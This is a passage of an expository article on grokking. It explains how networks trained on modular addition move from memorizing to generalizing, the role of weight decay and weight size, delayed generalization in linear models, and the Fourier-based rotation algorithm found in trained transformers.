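# Grokking: how trained networks pass from memorizing to generalizing, and whether credit should follow the mechanism

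## Background: addition tables, stored answers and learned rules

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which a network learns to answer all its training examples correctly, keeps failing on new examples for a long time, and then, with further training, begins to answer those correctly too. Much of what researchers know about it comes from one small problem, addition on a circle of numbers. A network can solve the examples it has seen by storing their answers, but a short rule also gives every answer, seen or unseen. Because researchers can work out what a network trained on this problem does internally, the problem also bears on the older question of whether credit for a correct answer should depend on how the reasoner reached it.

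### Adding on a clock

In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) introduce modular addition with the example of a clock, where five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The same arithmetic works on a clock with any number of hours p, called the modulus, if the hours are numbered from 0 to p − 1. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For instance, 4 + 4 modulo 5 is 3, because dividing 8 by 5 leaves a remainder of 3.

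All the sums modulo p fit into a table with p rows and p columns. An experimenter picks some of the cells at random as the training set and trains a network on those sums and their answers. The remaining cells are the held-out set, used only for testing. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the paper that first described the phenomenon, compares the task to solving a Sudoku. Because both sets come from one finite table, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes failure on the held-out cells to the network not having captured the rule behind the table, rather than to an unfamiliar kind of question.

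The network receives the numbers as bare symbols. Each one is usually encoded as a list of p digits, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position identifies the symbol. This encoding doesn't show that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Power and colleagues point out that if p is prime, adding modulo p − 1 and multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo p are the same task with the symbols renamed. Any order the network learns among the symbols has to come from how they combine in the training examples.

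### Logits, loss and weight decay

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. For an input pair (a, b), it produces p scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the network's answer. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results turns the logits into probabilities.

The loss measures how badly the network's probabilities match the correct answers. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to an example's correct answer. In a task with five possible answers, if all five logits are 0, the correct answer has a probability of one fifth and the loss is 1.61. If the correct logit rises to 4 and the others stay at 0, the probability rises to 93% and the loss falls to 0.07. At 8, the loss is about 0.001.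 The network's answer is already right at 4, so raising the logit to 8 lowers the loss without changing the accuracy. Training can therefore keep changing a network that already gets every training example right.

At each training step, a program computes the loss on training examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

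Many experiments add weight decay, a pressure that shrinks the weights towards zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training then minimizes as

total loss = cross-entropy + α × ½‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights together, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and α sets the strength of the pressure. The two terms pull against each other. Once a network's answers are right, larger logits lower the cross-entropy, and a network typically gets larger logits from larger weights, which the other term penalizes. A weight stays large only where it lowers the cross-entropy by enough to make up for the penalty.

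### An example modulo 5

Zhao illustrates the two ways of fitting a training set with a table of 25 cells. Train on three sums modulo 5:

- (1,2) → 3
- (1,4) → 0
- (3,4) → 2

A lookup table is a list that pairs each input with a stored output and computes nothing else. Here it has entries for only the three training sums, where it gives the same answers as the rule. It has no entry for (2,4), while the rule gives 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

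They are also far from the only candidates, because there are 5²² ways to fill the other 22 cells, about 2.4 quadrillion, and every resulting table agrees with the three examples. The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the general point in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that any number of classifiers fit a given set of data perfectly but behave differently on unseen cases. Something other than fit has to narrow the choice, and in machine learning such a prior restriction or preference is called inductive bias.

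The right bias can help a solver a great deal. Suppose a solver assumes only that the five symbols stand for the hours of a five-hour clock, in some unknown order. Let h(1) be the hour that the symbol 1 stands for, and likewise for the other symbols.

From (1,2) → 3 the solver gets h(1) + h(2) = h(3), and from (3,4) → 2, h(3) + h(4) = h(2). Adding these equations gives h(1) + h(4) = 0, and since (1,4) → 0, the symbol 0 must stand for hour zero. If h(1) is t, then h(4) is −t, which equals 4t on this clock, and the hours 2t and 3t remain for the symbols 2 and 3. Only h(2) = 2t and h(3) = 3t satisfy h(1) + h(2) = h(3). So h(2) + h(4) is 6t, which equals t, the hour of the symbol 1. A solver who is looking for a clock can therefore work out the whole table from three examples, but without some such assumption the examples determine only their own three cells.

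A memorizing solution is a setting of the network's weights that gives the right answers on trained examples by storing them separately. A generalizing solution uses one procedure to compute the answers for both trained and unseen examples. Unlike a paper list, even a memorizing network will output something for (2,4), because it produces a logit for each of the five answers whatever the input.

### The table modulo 113

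The standard case is larger. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the prime modulus 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. They trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. Their network was a small, single-layer version of the transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models. They trained it for 40,000 epochs of one step each, since every step used the entire training set. At their settings, weight decay took 0.1% off every weight at each step, so a weight that received no other updates would have halved in about 700 steps.

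If the answers follow no pattern, which is the worst case, a network needs n × log₂V bits to memorize n answers with V possibilities each, according to Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). Each of those 3,830 answers is one of 113 possibilities and takes log₂(113), or about 6.8 bits, so the whole training set takes about 26,000 bits. That is a little over three kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. The figure is an upper limit because a + b equals b + a, so some entries could be left out.

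A network of this size has enough room to memorize the training set, so lack of space does not push it towards the rule. Song and Ye trained small transformers on random answers until they could fit no more, and estimated a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. Nanda and colleagues' network has roughly 226,000 weights, based on the dimensions they report. If the same rate held for its somewhat different design, it could store nearly seven times as much information as the training set requires.

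A programmer can write the rule as (a+b)%113, and this short expression covers the 8,900 or so held-out pairs without getting longer, whereas a stored table grows with every pair added to it. The length of the expression doesn't determine how many weights a network needs to carry out the rule, because a network has no built-in operation for taking remainders and must build one from multiplications and additions.

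### Networks that fit random labels

Before anyone had described grokking, researchers knew that networks could fit data containing no rule. The best-known demonstration is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so one cat might be labeled a truck and the next a frog. They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the relabeled photographs without changing the training settings.

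One of these networks, a small version of a design called Inception, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels, the same design also reached 100% in training, but it scored between 86% and 89% on the test images. Only the test scores showed that the second network had learned something about photographs.

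The networks also fitted random pixels, so the effect did not depend on the images having any structure. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories. Weight decay did not reliably prevent this kind of fitting. Some designs still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly with it switched on, though AlexNet failed to converge.

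Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of digits in each input. For the 3,830 training pairs modulo 113, each coded as two lists of 113 digits, that comes to 7,886 weights. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, and the experiments show that ordinary training finds such weights.

A perfect training score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a rule. Networks that have memorized the same examples may still give different answers for an input they have never seen, such as (2,4) in the small example. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained twenty networks on the same randomly labelled photographs, each from different random starting weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images they disagreed more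 and more as training went on, while each became more confident in its own predictions. Their predictions on new images thus depended heavily on their starting weights. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either set. The result applies to addition tables only by analogy, but it is a reason to distrust confidence as a sign that a network has found the rule.

Attri and Guth also found that as the training set grew, a network needed fewer presentations of each example to memorize it, with the number falling towards a floor of about 35 for random labels. The cause is unknown. If the network stored each pair independently, this number should not depend on how many unrelated examples were in the training set. So "lookup table" fairly describes what a memorizing network achieves, but only roughly describes how it stores the answers.

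A network can also memorize answers and learn a rule at the same time. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on half of a modular addition table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay or other regularization, a network could reproduce nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still answer nearly all the held-out sums correctly. It had learned the rule and memorized the exceptions. A high held-out score therefore shows that such a network has learned something general, but not that all its correct training answers came from the rule.

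### Rational credit

The philosophical question is whether these differences should affect rational credit, the judgment that a system's correct answers show its own rationality and are not merely correct. On the output view, rational credit depends only on what a system does or would do, including how it would answer questions nobody has asked yet. On the mechanism view, it depends partly on the internal process that produces the answers. Two systems are the same on the training set if they give the same answer to every training example. They may still differ on other inputs, as the three-entry list and the rule do at (2,4). Two systems are the same on the whole domain if they give the same answer to every possible input, as a list of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 and the rule for computing them would. The output view has to give such systems equal credit, but the mechanism view allows a difference.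 The philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine, which converses by looking up every reply in a stored list, raises the same issue for conversation.

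## The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing

### The first experiments

In the experiments that introduced grokking, Power and colleagues trained networks on twelve operations that each combine two symbols into a third. Nine were arithmetic modulo 97, ranging from addition and division to polynomials such as x² + xy + y². The other three combined permutations of five objects, of which there are 120. Each network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

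Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number whose product with y is x. Without y = 0, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells, and the network trained on half of them. It answered nearly all of these correctly within 1,000 steps. Its held-out accuracy showed very little improvement until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so by that measure the network was still getting worse on unseen cells long after it had fitted the training set. The team discovered the effect because one member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*

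The delay was this long partly because the team switched off weight decay for the division run, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay and lasted 100,000 steps.

The delay was much longer with smaller training sets. On one of the permutation tasks, with between 25% and 30% of the table in the training set, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40% to 50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase over five points. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much larger training sets, the training and held-out accuracy curves ran close together, with little delay between them.

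Weight decay more than halved the data a network needed to generalize, compared with most other changes tested. Pulling the weights towards their starting values also helped, though less than pulling them towards zero. Symmetric operations such as x + y tended to need less data than similar asymmetric ones such as x − y. For x³ + xy² + y, no network generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table, so long training after a perfect fit doesn't guarantee generalization.

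### Four outcomes of training

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, mapped where the delay appears. They trained networks at many combinations of weight decay and learning rate, the setting that determines how far each step moves the weights. They then sorted the runs by when accuracy passed 90%:

| Outcome | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Held-out accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
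|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Despite their names, these labels describe only the timing of the accuracy curves. A run is labeled "comprehension" if it generalizes promptly, regardless of what the network does internally.

Most of the maps come from a small network in two parts. An encoder gives each symbol an embedding, which is a trainable list of numbers, and a decoder turns the sum of two embeddings into an answer. In one task the network learned ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, with 45 of the 55 possible pairs for training. When the decoder learned fast and the embeddings slowly, the network memorized, because the decoder could fit the training pairs before the embeddings had moved into a useful arrangement. On the maps, grokking lay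 between comprehension and memorization, and Liu and colleagues interpreted it as a sign of badly tuned settings. Results from a transformer learning addition modulo 53 supported this interpretation. With a high rate of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared.

Pearce and colleagues saw a similar order when they trained over a thousand small networks on a different task, deciding whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks kept memorizing. With more of it, they generalized after a delay, and with still more, training and test loss fell together. Too much weight decay stopped them from learning anything.

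The border between grokking and comprehension is a matter of convention. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) keeps the four names but raises the accuracy threshold to 95%, and it counts a run as comprehension if held-out accuracy is at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. Suppose a network has 60% held-out accuracy at that point, takes another 5,000 steps to pass 90%, and ends at 99%. This run would count as grokking under the 2022 criteria but as comprehension under the 2026 criteria. The 2026 experiments also covered tables of x to the power y, with moduli from 97 to 1,997. As the modulus grew, memorization disappeared from the map and comprehension spread, while grokking occurred mainly at intermediate moduli. Song and Ye found that the size of the network matters too.

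### Changing the size of the weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced and removed grokking by changing the overall size of the weights (‖θ‖ in the weight decay formula), as we would expect if grokking depends on the settings.

In "Omnigrok: Grokking Beyond Algorithmic Data", Liu and colleagues trained networks while holding the overall size of the weights fixed at one value after another. Plotted against weight size, the training loss was L-shaped, falling from a high value at small weights and staying near zero above a certain size. The held-out loss was U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate size. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data while its weights are still too large for it to do well on new data. Weight decay then shrinks the weights to the intermediate size, where the network generalizes.

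The length of the wait follows from this picture. Let w₀ be the size of the weights at the start and w_c the size at which the network generalizes. If nothing but weight decay acts on the weights after the fit, and it shrinks them at a rate γ, their size after a time t is w₀e^(−γt). It reaches w_c when

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

so halving the weight decay should double the wait. For a transformer learning addition modulo 113, this inverse relation held across roughly two orders of magnitude.

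To produce a delay on images, the team used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on which networks normally generalize without delay. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the starting weights by a constant (nine in one set of runs). The network fitted the 1,000 images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. The same method had a weaker effect on film reviews. With 1,000 reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, a network fitted its training set within about 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000, without a sharp jump.

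*Omnigrok* explains the difference in delay between tasks by how much each depends on learning a good internal encoding. A network can classify digits with decent accuracy from raw pixels, but it can only guess at unseen sums in an addition table until it has learned a useful encoding of the symbols.

To remove the delay on addition modulo 113, the team started the network with weights at 0.8 times their usual size and rescaled them after every step to keep that size constant. Training and held-out accuracy then rose almost together. In an ordinary run, the weights grew while the network was fitting the training set, peaked during the period of poor generalization, and ended smaller than they started.

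These experiments are good evidence that the size of the weights can control the delay, but weaker evidence that weight decay is always the cause. The division run of Power and colleagues generalized without weight decay, as did one of the *Omnigrok* runs, in which a network predicted a property of molecules. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark infer that in such cases training itself must favor some solutions over others, an effect known as implicit regularization.

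### Delays in models that only compute weighted sums

Popular accounts of grokking tend to combine the claim that held-out accuracy rises late with the claim that the network has switched from storing answers to computing them. Only the second claim is about what happens inside the network, and several much simpler models show the delay without the switch.

Grokking has no strict definition. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers tend to regard a case as more typical of grokking if the delay is long, the training accuracy is nearly perfect and the jump in test accuracy is abrupt. The abruptness often depends on plotting accuracy instead of loss. Accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, so a model can improve steadily for a long time before many of its answers become correct at about the same time.

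In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) calculated this delay exactly for a model that multiplies each of its d input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. A "teacher" model with fixed weights supplies the right answers, and a "student" model of the same form learns from N random examples. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a small tolerance.

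Let D be the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's. The average squared error on new inputs is ‖D‖², which weights every direction of D equally. The training loss instead weights each direction by how much the training inputs vary along it. Training removes the error along each direction at a rate proportional to that same variation, so the errors that last longest add least to the training loss.

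When there are more examples than weights, so that λ = d/N is below 1, the held-out loss late in training is about 1/(1 − √λ)² times the training loss. At λ = 0.9 that is a factor of 380. Both losses are falling at the same exponential rate, so the held-out loss reaches the tolerance later, and for a very small tolerance the delay is

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, the formula gives a delay of about 700 steps at λ = 0.5 and about 56,000 at λ = 0.9.

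The student computes a weighted sum before, during and after the jump. It also has no memorizing solution, because when there are more examples than weights, only the teacher's weights fit every example exactly. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump is an artifact of how they define accuracy, not a transition from memorization to understanding.

Two later results weaken the possible objection that a delay created by a tolerance isn't real grokking. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) measured the error directly, with no tolerance for counting answers as correct. They studied ridge regression, a weighted sum trained with weight decay, in the case where there are more weights than examples. They proved that the training error falls early, while the error on new inputs stays high long afterwards but eventually becomes as small as one likes. A small enough weight decay makes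 the delay arbitrarily long.

In their simplest case, the right answer is always 0 and the student starts with random weights. Training soon cancels the effect of those weights on the training inputs, but the examples don't constrain the weights in the remaining directions. Only weight decay shrinks those, and it works slowly. The student hasn't stored anything, and its errors on new inputs come from the leftover starting weights.

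In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found a delay in accuracy itself, without weight decay. Their model separates two classes of points with a flat boundary. Late in training, the points nearest the boundary have the most influence, and if most of them belong to one class, they push the boundary away from its best position. The boundary then moves back very slowly, and test accuracy recovers only as it moves back.

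Delays also occur in settings other than gradient-trained sums with many random inputs. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced one in a linear regression with two training points. Each input consisted of a number x and three distracting features, x², x³ and sin(100x). The starting weights were 0.0005 for x and 0.9 for each distracting feature. Held-out accuracy lagged well behind training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and caught up at around epoch 2,000, though it didn't always reach 100%. The team reported that the delay needed very specific conditions.

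Their Gaussian processes needed no such starting point. A Gaussian process predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to known inputs, and training adjusts how quickly the influence of a known input fades with distance. These models also showed a delay, including on a task where 37 of the 40 input features were irrelevant. When the team removed the penalty on complexity, the delay disappeared from both the regression and the Gaussian processes. The student model of Levi and colleagues had no penalty, so the two delays can't have the same cause, even though the curves look alike.

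### A delay with nothing memorized

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network that could not memorize its data. It had three layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them, so it computed a single linear map. The data contained a strong pattern, a weak pattern and random noise. No linear map can reproduce the noise in every example, so the training error could not reach zero.

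The delay came from a barrier between ignoring a weak pattern and learning it. With three layers, the weight penalty for representing a pattern at a small strength s grows as s^(2/3), while the resulting reduction in error is at first only proportional to s. Near zero, s^(2/3) is much larger than s, so a small step towards representing the weak pattern adds more penalty than it removes error. Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately started the network without the weak pattern, and it could learn the pattern only when the randomness of training, which uses a different small batch of examples at each step, happened to push it over the barrier.

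In the run closest to ordinary grokking, the network was trained on 25 examples and tested on 10,000. Both errors plateaued, with the test error higher than the training error. After about 1,500 epochs the network learned the weak pattern, and the test error fell sharply to near the training error.

This isn't grokking in the strict sense, because the network never fitted its training data completely and the researchers had deliberately caused it to get stuck. It does show that the delay can occur without memorization. When the test error dropped, the network went from representing one pattern to representing two, but it had not been storing answers before then. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may cover several different phenomena that look alike.

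### What the curve leaves open

A simple model can also change in a way that resembles the shift from memorizing to generalizing. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes a model trained on 400 examples, where one input determines the label exactly and 360 others are irrelevant. The model first fits the training labels through chance correlations with the irrelevant inputs, and only later through the informative one. It can do this without weight decay, and too much weight decay keeps it from reaching the target accuracy. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports a case from modular arithmetic itself, where a method based on similarity between inputs, with no neural network, goes from near-zero to perfect test accuracy as it gradually learns features suited to the task. Neural networks that solve the same task learn features with the same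 structure.

A delayed curve alone doesn't prove that the mechanism changed, even if we know what kind of model produced it. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that this problem arises within a single type of transformer. They trained networks on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that chain two facts together, such as when Barack's wife was born. To answer by the expected route, a network has to identify the connecting item (here, Michelle) in its middle layers and then look up the second fact. The researchers decoded those layers to check whether the connecting item was there.

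With the original training set, the networks fitted their training questions after about 100,000 steps, but their answers to unseen chains stabilized only after a million. By then they were using the expected route, through the connecting item. The researchers then added training questions in which the facts reserved for testing appeared only as the second link. The curves still matched the description of grokking, but the networks no longer reached the correct answers through the connecting item. When the added questions used these facts in both positions, the networks learned the expected route within 300,000 steps, without the long delay.

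Even when an item can't be decoded from a layer, the network may be using it in some other form. But a further test supports the finding. He and colleagues taught the networks new facts, and those that had grokked without the expected route memorized the facts but did not learn to chain them with old ones. Networks with the route could often chain a new fact with old ones immediately when the new fact came first in the chain, but not when it came second. For modular addition, the evidence that a network changes its method comes from its weights, in which researchers have found an algorithm that adds by rotation.

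## How a trained network adds by rotation

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered their trained transformer, which had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table, and found an algorithm they had not built into it. The network converts each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and scores every possible answer by how closely that answer's angle matches the total.

### Numbers as angles

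If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are equally spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/p, where 2π is a full turn. Adding b means turning by a further 2πb/p. This also gives the remainder after division by p, because a sum of p or more passes a full turn and lands on the same point as the sum minus p.

The steps around the circle can also be larger. At frequency k, each step covers k/p of a full turn, so the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. On a seven-hour clock, frequency 2 puts the numbers around the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. When p is prime, every frequency from 1 to p − 1 puts each number at a different point. Frequencies k and p − k are mirror images with the same cosines, which leaves 3 distinct frequencies modulo 7 and 56 modulo 113.

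A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. Write w for 2πk/p. From the coordinates of a and b, two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A third identity compares the sum with each candidate answer c:

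cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or p, which is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. For any other candidate, the cosine is less than 1. The network computes this cosine at a few frequencies and takes a weighted sum to get the logit for c. Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of breaking patterns into waves.

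### Working out 5 + 4 modulo 7

Since 5 + 4 is 9, the right answer modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives

(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of the number 2, at 102.9 degrees.

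Comparing this point with all seven candidates, and doing the same at frequencies 2 and 3, produces these scores:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
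| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone ranks the right answer, 2, first, but the neighboring answers 1 and 3 score 0.62. At the other frequencies, those neighbors are far from 2 on the circle, so they score below zero.

The wrong answers all score −0.5 because the cosines of seven points evenly spaced around a circle add up to 0. The point at angle zero contributes 1, so the other six contribute −1 in total. Those six form three mirror-image pairs, and the two points in each pair have the same cosine. Each wrong answer's score is the sum of one cosine from each pair, which is half of −1, or −0.5.

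If these scores were the logits, the right answer would have a probability of about 31% with frequency 1 alone and about 85% with all three frequencies. Doubling every score would raise both probabilities. A network can therefore make the right answer more probable either by using more frequencies or by increasing the amplitude of its waves.

### Why one frequency is not enough modulo 113

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighboring points are so close together that a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the nearest wrong answers, which score 0.998. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers come that close. At frequency 14, they are the numbers 8 places away from the right answer, because each place is 14/113 of a turn and eight of them make 112/113.

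Frequency 35 gives those same two candidates −0.99, so adding the two waves rules them out. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves had a height of 1, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, would score about 2.6.

The trained network's loss on unseen sums was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which requires the right answer to lead by roughly 15 logits. A single wave would need a height of about 9,700 to produce that lead, while five equal waves would need only about 6 each. Using several frequencies therefore incurs a much smaller penalty under weight decay.

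The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) models the frequencies as random draws and shows that a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the correct answer a good lead over the others. The number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. Using every frequency gives the largest possible lead, but a network can answer correctly with far fewer.

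### Where the steps happen in the transformer

The transformer receives three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. It represents each symbol as 128 numbers, called an embedding. Four attention heads then move information about a and b to the position of the equals sign. Next, each neuron in a hidden layer of 512 computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. A final set of weighted sums produces the 113 logits.

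The network looks up the cosines and sines in its embedding. It receives a as a list of zeros with a single 1, so multiplying that list by the embedding weights selects the stored values for a. Five frequencies require ten values for each number, or 1,130 in all, compared with 12,769 entries in a full table of answers. The network looks up each number separately, then computes anything that depends on both numbers.

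The identities for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) call for products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), which no weighted sum of the separate waves can supply. Attention is one source of them. An attention head takes a weighted average of the information about a and b, and the weights of that average also depend on a and b. In this network, the share of attention going to a was close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

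with a single frequency for each head and small constants α and β. The formula accounted for at least 97.9% of the variation in every head. Since the information being averaged also consists of waves, applying these shares multiplies waves by waves. Two heads produced products in this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two shared frequency 42 and had opposite attention patterns, so their combined effect was mainly to strengthen the waves at all five frequencies.

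The hidden layer also computes products. Squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) gives 2cos(wa)cos(wb) along with two other terms. ReLU doesn't square its input, but any nonlinearity in a neuron's response can have a similar effect.

Once the hidden activations contain cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), the network can compare a+b with each candidate c by taking a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for a given c. The output weights store these constants for all 113 candidates and sum the results across frequencies in the same step.

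### Evidence from the trained weights

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the trained network added this way by using the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus 56 waves, one for each frequency. A list without periodic structure spreads over all the waves. The embedding weights were concentrated on six frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only the five named above, which the researchers call the key frequencies.

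The output weights had the predicted form as well. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced the map from the hidden neurons to the logits with an error under 0.55% of its overall size. The researchers then checked what the hidden layer was supplying to each pattern. For the cosine at frequency 14, it was mostly

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

which is very nearly 44 times the identity for cos(w(a+b)). Across the ten patterns, a single wave in a + b accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation.

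The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 input pairs, or about 1.44 million logits. A sum of five waves in a + b − c, with only their five heights fitted to the data, explained 95% of the variance in those logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves of a single frequency and products of two such waves explained over 85% of the variance.

A good fit could still describe a by-product of the real computation. Ablation addresses this possibility by changing the network and measuring what happens to its loss:

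| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted waves and products | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that are waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything outside the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the hidden activity that feeds the ten output patterns | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
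| Remove the hidden activity that feeds the ten output patterns | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without those ten patterns the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies improved the loss. This is strong evidence that the network did not depend on some further method that the waves failed to describe, because deleting such a method should have raised the loss.

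Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same result with other frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing their key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus. Every network that had weight decay and generalized correctly used some version of the algorithm, though some fit it less closely. One network trained on 80% of the table had only two key frequencies, and waves at those frequencies explained 64% of the variance in its logits. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay didn't concentrate their embeddings on a few frequencies.

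Related networks also depend on a limited set of frequencies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that had learned addition modulo 31 by standard training needed an average of 6.7 of their 15 frequencies to recover 95% of their test accuracy.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the method extends to multiplication in a transformer trained on modular products. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents on a six-hour clock. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ modulo 7, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network that encodes each number by its exponent can therefore multiply by rotation.

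### How neurons cancel each other's errors

According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the original analysis described the waves entering and leaving the hidden layer, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Checking the layer's output for every possible input confirms the result but doesn't explain how the neurons produce it.

The explanation depends on each neuron's phase, the point in the cycle where its wave starts. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies these phases in a simpler network with 512 hidden neurons and no attention. The modulus was 23, and most runs trained on all 529 possible sums, so those runs show how the finished solution works but don't test generalization.

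In the trained network, each neuron's input weights followed a single wave, cos(wa + φ), with its own phase φ. Its output weights followed a wave of the same frequency with twice the phase, cos(wc + 2φ). Yip and colleagues had found the same doubling in their transformer. Neurons that shared a frequency had phases spread almost evenly around the circle.

He and colleagues worked out what such a neuron contributes if it squares its input. Its addition to the logit for c is proportional to

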